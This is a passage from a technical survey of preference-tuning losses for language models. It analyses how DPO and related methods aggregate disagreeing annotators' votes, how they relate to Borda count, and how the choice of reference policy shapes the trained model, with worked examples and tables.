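| Group Q | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Each annotator votes according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own group's scores.

| Vote | Group P | Group Q | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

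In the pooled votes, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 50.2% of the time and $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so $y_2$ should beat $y_3$ 57.7% of the time, but the actual rate is 52.0%. The votes also violate strong stochastic transitivity, so changing the shape of the choice curve would not remove the mismatch.

Shirali and colleagues prove the general point by comparing three responses in a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, the chances of the votes "$y_1$ over $y_2$", "$y_2$ over $y_3$" and "$y_3$ over $y_1$" have the same product as the chances of the three opposite votes. Averaging over groups breaks this equality. In this example, the two products are 11.0% and 13.8%.

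DPO still has to give each response one implicit reward. It therefore combines the two groups by some rule, although nobody chose one.

### DPO ranks responses by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled votes ranks responses by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. When there are several groups of annotators, a response's Borda count is its win rate averaged over randomly chosen annotators and over alternatives drawn from the response distribution, $D$.

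The proof is short. At the minimum of the DPO loss, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$, and the left side is the average win rate that the trained policy predicts for it. A response with a higher implicit reward than another has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its Borda count must be higher too. The argument requires unlimited votes, a flexible policy, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from $D$.

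The other losses also use average win rates. IPO does so by design, and SimPO with zero margin orders length-adjusted probabilities by Borda count. When KTO trains on pairs, it uses only how often each response won and lost.

Because the Borda count is an average over $D$, it depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Keep $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally common and let $d$ be the share of $y_3$ in the data. The difference in Borda count between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is then

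$$0.0545\,d - 0.0021\,(1-d)$$

The first term is positive because $y_1$ beats $y_3$ more often than $y_2$ does (57.5% versus 52.0%). The second term is negative because $y_1$ narrowly loses to $y_2$. The two terms cancel when $d$ is 3.73%.

| Share of $y_3$ | Borda count of $y_1$ | Borda count of $y_2$ | Ranked first by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | $y_2$ |
| 3.73% | 50.18% | 50.18% | Tie |
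| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | $y_1$ |
| 33.3% | 52.4% | 50.7% | $y_1$ |

Raising the share of $y_3$ from 2% to 4% therefore switches DPO's preferred response from $y_2$ to $y_1$, even though no annotator has changed their mind and $y_2$ has the highest average score in both cases. Collecting more votes would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

The effect of the switch depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response one third, the trained policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ about 35% each before and after the switch. With $\beta = 0.003$, the value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of $y_1$ rises from 21% to 55%. The gap between DPO and the best policy for the average score is easier to see when all three responses are equally common. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then gives the responses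 37%, 34% and 29%, whereas the best policy for the average score would give them 31%, 51% and 19%.

These differences all come from votes that go against a group's own ranking. Group Q scores $y_1$ only one point below $y_3$, so it votes for $y_1$ over $y_3$ 27% of the time, and those votes raise $y_1$'s count. If nobody voted against their own ranking, every pair would split evenly and the three responses would tie whatever the data mix. If score gaps had half as much effect on votes, $y_2$ would rank first at equal shares. A developer could therefore change DPO's ranking by recruiting less careful annotators with the same values.

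Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers inferred scores for each option among Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%), then calculated the pairwise votes those scores would produce. When all options were sampled equally often, C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. D had the highest average score. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability between options changed the Borda winner.

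A change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough. The respondents answered multiple-choice questions about themselves and never compared two options, so a model predicted the pairwise votes. We don't know how often the ranking of a chatbot's responses would change.

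### Strong preferences count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and takes 1 point away from the others. Including it adds 1.2 points per student on average, but 80% of students would vote against it.

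If annotators vote without error and sampling is uniform, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own score distributions. Turning scores into percentiles compresses the extremes, so a response that someone loves gains little over one they merely like best.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When scores are linear in a response's features and the feature differences within pairs follow a normal distribution, standard reward learning recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ across pairs, where $p$ is their chance of choosing one response over the other. Someone who is equally likely to choose either response in every pair gets a weight of 0.25, while someone who always has a 99% chance of choosing one of them gets about 0.01.

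Borda count and the average agree when each person's deviations from the average score are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. Groups P and Q don't meet this condition, because their scores for $y_2$ are 4 points either side of the average, but they give $y_3$ the same score.

Giving annotators different instructions can have the same effect as choosing annotators with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1%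 for the model trained on both.

They also trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. They then ranked responses by a very low percentile of that distribution, so a response had to score well under both kinds of label to rank highly. This cut the 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal shares, $y_1$ ranks first in the example. If members of group Q exaggerated their mild preference and never voted for $y_1$ over $y_3$, $y_1$ would fall to last place.

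### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues take the average score as the proper target. Because votes reveal only differences between scores, the paper requires that adding a constant to all of one group's scores leave the outcome unchanged. It proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores meet this requirement. Choosing the response with the highest minimum group score, for instance, violates it.

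The average is still a debatable standard. In this model, group Q's 6-point gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ means only that the group votes very consistently on that pair. A careful annotator therefore has larger gaps than a careless one with the same values, and so has more influence on the average. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

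We cannot determine the average preference from anonymous votes. Suppose 56% of votes favour $y_2$ over $y_1$. Everyone might prefer $y_2$ by 0.24 points, or 90% of people might prefer it by 0.5 points while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points below $y_1$. Both populations produce the same vote share, but in the second the average favours $y_1$ by 0.6 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for annotators who vote without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice. Their simplest proof takes any population, multiplies everyone's scores by a large number $\gamma$, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up only $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average score of every response stays the same, but the pooled votes approach coin flips as $\gamma$ grows. Since this works for any ranking,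 an algorithm that always found the average ranking from a fixed number of votes would have to recover every ranking from the same coin flips.

Knowing which votes came from the same annotator helps measure how much preferences vary. In the example with the offended minority, suppose each annotator votes twice, independently, on the same pair. If everyone had the same 56% chance of choosing $y_2$, 31.4% of annotators would choose it both times. With the split population the figure is 34.9%, because the people who like $y_2$ tend to choose it again. Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate how much score gaps vary between people, and add a correction to DPO. Annotators don't have to repeat a vote, because a model trained on pairs of different votes by the same person can predict the repeat rate. In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved DPO's preferred responses to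 those with the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no estimator that minimises an average loss over anonymous votes can consistently recover this variation. The score distributions that Siththaranjan and colleagues learn from anonymous votes therefore depend on the form they assume for those distributions.

Suppose instead that a member of every group labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a version of DPO then consistently finds the best policy for the average score if it trains only on unanimous pairs. The odds of a unanimous vote are the product of the independent annotators' odds, so their score gaps add. For $y_2$ against $y_1$, group P's gap is −5 and group Q's is 6, which sum to 1. $y_2$ therefore wins unanimous votes with odds of $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1. Dividing the sum by the number of groups gives the average gap of 0.5. However, the groups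 agree on this pair only 0.9% of the time, so training would discard 99.1% of its labels.

They prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three groups. Any consistent loss that trains the policy directly, and depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies, must have zero gradient on every pair where the groups disagree. At the right policy, the gradients from all possible voting patterns must cancel for every set of group preferences with the same average gap. The gradients from the two unanimous patterns can cancel because the ratio of their frequencies depends only on that average. But the frequencies of split patterns change when one group's gap grows and another's shrinks, even if the average stays the same, so no fixed nonzero gradients for those patterns can cancel in every case.

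Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B, with simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the average score on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To build the training set, they resampled votes on each pair until the groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels. Developers who know the groups can avoid discarding labels by training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data before running DPO.

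### How much average satisfaction the losses can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness $s$, so the chance of choosing one response over another is $\sigma$ of $s$ times the difference in utility. (They write $\beta$ for $s$, but it describes annotators and has nothing to do with DPO's $\beta$.)

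With one vote per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

Without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, DPO's distortion is at most the square of this number. For large $s$, its worst-case distortion is at least about $s$, which is twice the best possible.

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for DPO, no KL limit |
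|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the best possible guarantee uses a population whose votes contain no information. In an example with $s = 5$, 19.9% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and all others 0.1. Votes then split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses, so no number of votes could identify the special response, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

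A KL limit can make DPO's worst case much worse, with distortion growing exponentially in $s$. With $s = 5$ again, suppose three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ are worth 0.2, 0 and 1 to 97.5% of people, and 0, 1 and 0 to the other 2.5%. Response $b$ beats $c$ 3.1% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 3.0% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, DPO ranks $b$ above $a$, although $a$ is worth about eight times as much on average and would win 71% of direct votes against $b$. This ranking does no harm if the policy can produce $c$, but if the reference policy almost never does, the KL limit forces a choice between $a$ and $b$, and DPO chooses $b$.

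That example requires $c$ to make up more than 99% of the sampled responses. Distortion measures the worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary datasets come close to it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the sampled responses come from the reference policy itself.

They also show that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. NLHF looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in pairwise votes, and it doesn't score individual responses. With no KL limit, its policy would always choose $y_2$ in the example of groups P and Q, because $y_2$ beats both alternatives.

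### Changing the loss

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator makes the average score recoverable by assuming that individual scores are symmetric around it. For every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority on any pair then favours the response with the higher average score, because symmetry splits the votes evenly when the averages are equal, and raising one average moves votes towards that response.

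The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with one that counts only how many votes the learned scores predict correctly. Two equally large groups are always symmetric around their average, so in the example it ranks $y_2$ first, then $y_1$, then $y_3$, whatever the share of $y_3$ in the data. However, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by such a small margin that separating the result from a tie by two standard errors takes about 225,000 votes on that pair. The population with the offended 10% isn't symmetric, so the method fails there and follows the 56% majority.

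In a test with 200 simulated personas based on real people's survey answers, the sign estimator disagreed with the average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for standard reward learning. This is encouraging because the personas did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption. However, GPT-4o-mini generated their preferences, and the "true" average came from a fitted linear model. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on reward models and did not train a policy with it.

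*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes smooth losses based on two voting rules. Copeland's rule counts how many opponents a response beats by majority, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Both rules would put $y_2$ first in the example. The Kemeny loss is $\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's and $\tau$ sets the smoothness. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the formula that Aouad and colleagues use in practice to approximate the sign estimator. The same loss can therefore be justified both as an estimate of the average under symmetry and as a voting rule that needs no hidden scores.

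The case for the Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice when fitted to a single pair, but the ordinary logistic loss does that too. The Copeland loss also penalises large score gaps. When this penalty is strong, the gaps stay small and the loss is nearly quadratic, like IPO's, so it ranks responses by Borda count rather than by Copeland score.

### Recording who voted

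Developers can avoid some of these limits by recording which annotator cast each vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that learns a few basic reward functions and represents each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of them. The method then needs very few votes to estimate a new person's weights.

Group membership is also useful when each person votes only once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes how to train a policy that can give different groups different answers. For every group named in advance, including overlapping ones, the policy approaches the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues showed to be possible for a whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning no loss. In an experiment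 with votes simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than generating open-ended text.

This approach doesn't help a developer who wants one policy for everybody, for example on questions of fact or safety. It also requires someone to decide in advance which groups count.

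### The case for Borda count

Borda count may be a reasonable way to settle disagreement. The usual complaint is that it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition, from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, says that the ranking of two options should not depend on how people rank a third. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. If someone ranks A above B with several options between them, that is some evidence that they strongly prefer A to B. Maskin proves that only Borda count satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with several widely accepted ones. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to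 finite numbers of voters.

Borda count also tends to favour options with broad support, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first although their average score is lower. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but a developer could equally call it a compromise. Medium summaries also win a narrow majority against each alternative, so Copeland's and Kemeny's rules would choose them too.

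*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another defence, in which Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Their result can't hold for repeated votes from randomly chosen people, because DPO can rank $y_1$ first in the example even though a majority prefers $y_2$ to each of the other two.

Maskin's argument only partly applies to preference tuning. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the classical Borda count gives each of them equal weight. In preference tuning, each response is compared with whatever other responses the developer's models generated, weighted by how often they appear in the data. That weighting changed the winner when the share of $y_3$ rose from 2% to 4%, and no theorem about elections justifies it. A developer who wants to defend DPO as a fair vote would need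 to say which responses should count as candidates and how much weight each should have.

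## What does the choice of reference policy commit a developer to?

Under DPO, an answer that the reference policy makes unlikely needs a larger majority to become likely, however many people vote. For a prompt with two answers, A and B, Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem about conflicting votes gives the majority A needs to overtake B.

| How much likelier the reference makes B | Majority A needs, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
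|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 90% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 99 times | 99% | 61% | 51% |
| 1.4 billion times | over 99.9% | 89% | 55% |

The case in the last row is more ordinary than it looks. If A and B are both 200 tokens long and the reference assigns A's tokens probabilities 10% lower on average than B's, the whole of B is 1.4 billion times as likely as the whole of A.

A reference policy can disfavour an answer for reasons nobody chose. In the South African example, it gave "Zuma" 50% and "Ramaphosa" 30%. A real model might do the same because much of its training text dates from before Ramaphosa took office in 2018. With $\beta = 1$, "Ramaphosa" then needs 62.5% of the votes to become as probable as "Zuma". An answer in a regional dialect or an unusual layout would be disfavoured in a similar way. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model away from incoherent text, but it also discourages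 text that is merely rare, because both have low probability under the reference policy.

### Three roles for one model

The same model usually supplies the starting weights, the reference probabilities in the loss, and, by assumption, the compared responses. The analysis in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, for example, assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy.

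Developers can separate these three jobs. LLM-jp-4's SFT model did all three, but Qwen models generated the pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) had no anchor, though in half of its main experiments the SFT model still supplied both the starting weights and the responses. A loss can also have several anchors. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a weighted sum of DPO losses, each with a different reference. On the earlier prompt, where 80% of annotators prefer A, one reference might give A 10% and another 50%. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, the target gives A 66%, whereas using either reference alone would give A 31% or 80%, respectively.

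The formula for DPO's population target includes the anchor but not the starting weights, which still matter because real training stops early. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods that skip a separate SFT stage do worse than those that include one. A "reference-free" loss therefore still depends on a particular model. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO stays fairly close to its starting model without any penalty, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' tendency to retain what they know.

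### Removing the reference means choosing a uniform one

Suppose a prompt has $N$ possible answers and the reference policy $u$ gives each a probability of $1/N$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x) + \log N = \log N - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Since $\log N$ is constant, penalising distance from the uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the goal of reward plus entropy leads to DPO's loss with the reference terms deleted:

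$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

A developer who deletes the reference policy replaces its prior over responses with one that treats every possible text as equally likely before any preference data is considered.

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and presents SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, deriving SimPO's margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the reference's log-probabilities for winner and loser. But the margin is a separate assumption, because a uniform reference gives both responses the same probability, which makes that difference zero. If annotators disagree about responses A and B, no other fixed reference could supply a constant margin either, because it would have to favour A on the records where A won and B on the records where B won.

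A uniform reference also biases the loss toward short answers at the start of training. If the starting model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of −2.2 and a 200-token answer has one of −44.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss above initially predicts that the short answer wins 98.6% of votes. If annotators prefer the long answer, training has to make up the whole difference. Meng and colleagues argue that the model does so by inflating the probabilities of long texts, which risks degenerate output. DPO avoids this if training starts from the reference policy, because the reference's log-probability also falls with length and the initial prediction is 50%.

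A developer could instead choose a reference policy that makes every next token equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token would then add 11.3 to the log-ratio, and the model would initially predict that the long answer wins almost every time. "No preference between responses" can therefore mean two things for text, one of which wrongly favors long answers and the other short ones.

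### What length normalisation assumes

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) makes the assumption behind this division explicit by writing the reward that the language model maximises as the response's length times a length-normalised reward.

Suppose annotators split 50 to 50 between a 10-token answer and a 200-token answer. DPO's target policy keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the reference policy. A uniform reference over whole texts makes the answers equally likely. SimPO with zero margin gives them the same average probability per token (geometric mean), which makes the longer answer far less likely as a whole. Each rule can fit the same votes exactly with a different policy, so the developer can't use the votes to choose between the rules and has to decide how likely the two answers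 should be relative to each other after an even vote.

Length normalisation helps in practice. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers to its own. When Meng and colleagues removed normalisation from SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

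Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, studied the same correction and observed a trade-off between the length of generated text and its score. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces the average with the variance of the information carried by each token, so its implicit reward depends on how evenly a response spreads its information.

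### Entropy as a substitute for the KL penalty

If a uniform reference is a reasonable choice, an entropy bonus should be able to replace the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They derive the same loss from reward plus entropy and state that SimPO's normalisation and margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation.

The experiment used online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps sampling new answers and a reward model scores them. Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, with either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus, which was tested at six sizes. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against existing summaries.

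At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty worked well, the runs with an entropy bonus overoptimised, meaning the reward model's scores rose while the summaries got worse. Cutting the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ made the smallest model stable and better than its SFT starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point with any bonus, even at half that rate. The largest model was stable at $10^{-7}$ but not at $10^{-6}$.

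Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens once a policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus is larger for responses the policy makes less likely, so it doesn't pull the policy back in the same way. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model at $10^{-6}$, which suggests that the entropy term contributed to the failure, but no setting they tried worked at 2.8 billion parameters.

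These are single runs on one task with old models, and the middle-sized model may have done worst by chance. They also test the goal behind the reference-free loss, not the offline loss. Offline, SimPO trained the smallest model well at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ but overoptimised at $10^{-6}$ with every margin tested.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a fixed margin can replace the reference in offline training, because the reference's average log-ratio between winner and loser stayed within a narrow range during DPO training. But they averaged over batches, which hides how much this log-ratio varies from pair to pair.

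### Experiments that change the reference

Liu and colleagues ran early experiments on the reference policy. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2. They first varied $\beta$ with the SFT model as the reference.

| Model | No DPO | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.02$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 14.03 | 16.06 | 16.25 | 12.36 |
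| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 9.38 | 10.46 | 7.86 | Unusable text |

Loosening the constraint improved performance up to a point, after which performance dropped suddenly, and the best value differed between the models. The reference policy's influence was also visible on held-out pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, Mistral's implicit reward ranked the winner higher 71.8% of the time, but the model gave the winner the higher probability only 49.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the SFT model.

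They then removed the reference from Mistral's loss, without normalising for length. The best score fell from 16.25 to 12.84, and the outputs became about twice as long as DPO's. In the SimPO experiment, the version without normalisation also scored below DPO. Together, these results suggest that much of the harm from deleting the reference comes from the effect on output length. The earlier comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which used normalisation and thorough tuning, found only small differences between DPO and SimPO.

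Finally, Liu and colleagues kept the starting weights but used a stronger model as the reference. Mistral's score rose to 20.25 with a later instruction-tuned Mistral as the reference, but reached only 15.37 with Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2 improved slightly with Llama 3, to 11.17, and fell below its starting score with the later Mistral. They conclude that the reference must resemble the model being trained. Part of Mistral's gain may come from imitating the reference, since the later Mistral itself scored 20.55, and training towards it still gave 18.74 at $\beta = 10$, where votes should have little influence.

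More recently, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, asked when the reference policy should influence training, focusing on pairs where it favours the loser. Suppose the winner starts out $e^3$ (about 20) times less likely than the loser, and training narrows this to $e^1$ (about 2.7) times. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's weight on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model would still produce the loser more often. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. A better reference policy doesn't remove the problem, since even a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO favoured the loser on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

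The HyPO loss ignores the reference on those pairs and otherwise matches DPO. In a run with identical settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. The full method adds a SimPO-trained anchor and a margin. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B scored 34.7% with the full method, compared with 30.7% with SimPO and 24.3% with DPO. Without the two additions, the average advantage over DPO across two Llama 3 models was still 4.7 points.

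HyPO's population target is harder to defend than its scores. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$, HyPO gives A 76% when 80% of votes favor A. If the vote is even, and so uninformative, DPO would leave A at the reference's 10%, but HyPO would raise it to 25% because it uses the reference only when B wins. Length may also matter, since a longer winner will usually have the lower log-probability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that HyPO amplifies a wrong label when the reference correctly favors the other answer.

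### How sharply the reference counts

Two references can rank all answers identically and still differ in how far apart they place them. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that DPO gives developers no separate control over this sharpness, and adds a second number, $\gamma$ (unrelated to SimPO's margin):

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}-\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

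DPO sets $\gamma$ equal to $\beta$. Factoring out $\beta$ shows that Cho's loss is DPO with a different reference, in which every probability is raised to the power $\gamma/\beta$ and rescaled. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the uniform reference. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, halfway between DPO and the uniform reference, A gets 57% in the two-answer example, compared with 31% under DPO.

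Cho argues that only the reference's ranking should matter, so two references with the same ranking should lead to much the same policy. Under the KL-regularised objective, they can lead to different policies, because the penalty for each change depends on the reference's actual probabilities. Those probabilities depend on details such as how long supervised fine-tuning lasted, and a developer could vary $\gamma$ to see whether such details matter.

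Cho also claims that DPO learns very little when the reference policy and the starting weights are the same model. This holds for the hinge version Cho analyses, whose loss starts at zero, but not for ordinary DPO, which initially gives every preference pair a weight of 0.5.

### Explicit preference optimization

*Explicit Preference Optimization* criticizes how DPO and IPO combine votes with the reference. With a single $\beta$, both losses push equally hard on prompts where the reference is already good and on prompts where it is poor. The paper proves, under mild conditions on the data, that if any loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO improves the policy where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse where the reference is good.

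The proposed alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. The simpler one treats the policy's probabilities as a prediction of the vote, $p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l) = \pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, defines $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same way, and minimises

$$\Big(p_\theta(y_w \succ y_l)-\big[\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \succ y_l)+1-\lambda\big]\Big)^2$$

On average over many votes, this pulls the prediction towards a weighted average of the reference's prediction and the true vote share, where the reference's prediction has weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. The other version takes the reference-free loss with $\beta = 1$ and adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, a penalty for moving away from the reference.

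| Prompt | Votes for A | Reference | DPO, $\beta=1$ | EXPO, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference already matches the votes | 80% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Reference disagrees with the votes | 80% | 10% | 31% | 45% |

Lowering $\lambda$ to zero moves EXPO to a policy that matches the votes, whereas lowering $\beta$ towards zero moves DPO and IPO to one that always gives the best answer. The paper confirmed both limits on a toy problem with three answers. On AlpacaEval 2, EXPO raised the length-controlled score of Llama 3 8B to 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO, but the unadjusted scores were both about 14.6%.

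DPO's move from 80% to 94% in the table is a fault only if the developer wants the policy to match the votes. A developer who wants the policy to give the preferred answer more often would welcome it. The criticism would also not apply if annotators had judged how much each answer improves on the reference. They would then have split evenly on a prompt where the reference was already ideal, and DPO would have left the policy at 80%.

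EXPO's averaging also limits how much the reference can suppress an answer. Suppose the reference makes B 1.4 billion times as likely as A, as in the earlier example of two 200-token answers, and 80% of annotators prefer A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, EXPO's target is for A to be chosen over B 40% of the time. The target would be only slightly higher, at 45%, if the reference chose A over B 10% of the time. This protects an answer that the reference disfavours by accident, but it equally protects one that the reference correctly makes almost impossible, if annotators were fooled into preferring it.

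## What do the losses assume about the responses compared and the model trained?

A preference dataset consists of prompts, a source for the first response, a source for the second, and judgements. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that developers directly specify everything except the judgements, which depend on the annotators. The choice of responses can decide which group prevails when annotators disagree. It also matters when annotators agree and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as they do in most of the examples below.

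### Responses that nobody compared

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single minimum if the response distribution and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that they give nonzero probability to exactly the same responses. The proof describes a policy by its logits, the raw scores $s(y)$ that a model converts into probabilities. Writing $\mu$ for the response distribution, the loss becomes

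$$\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2 + \text{linear and constant terms}$$

This function curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. If $\mu(y)$ is zero for a response that the policy can give, the loss doesn't depend on that response's logit, so it is flat in a second direction, and moving in that direction changes the policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO also has a unique optimum when both distributions cover every response, though in general this optimum has no explicit formula.

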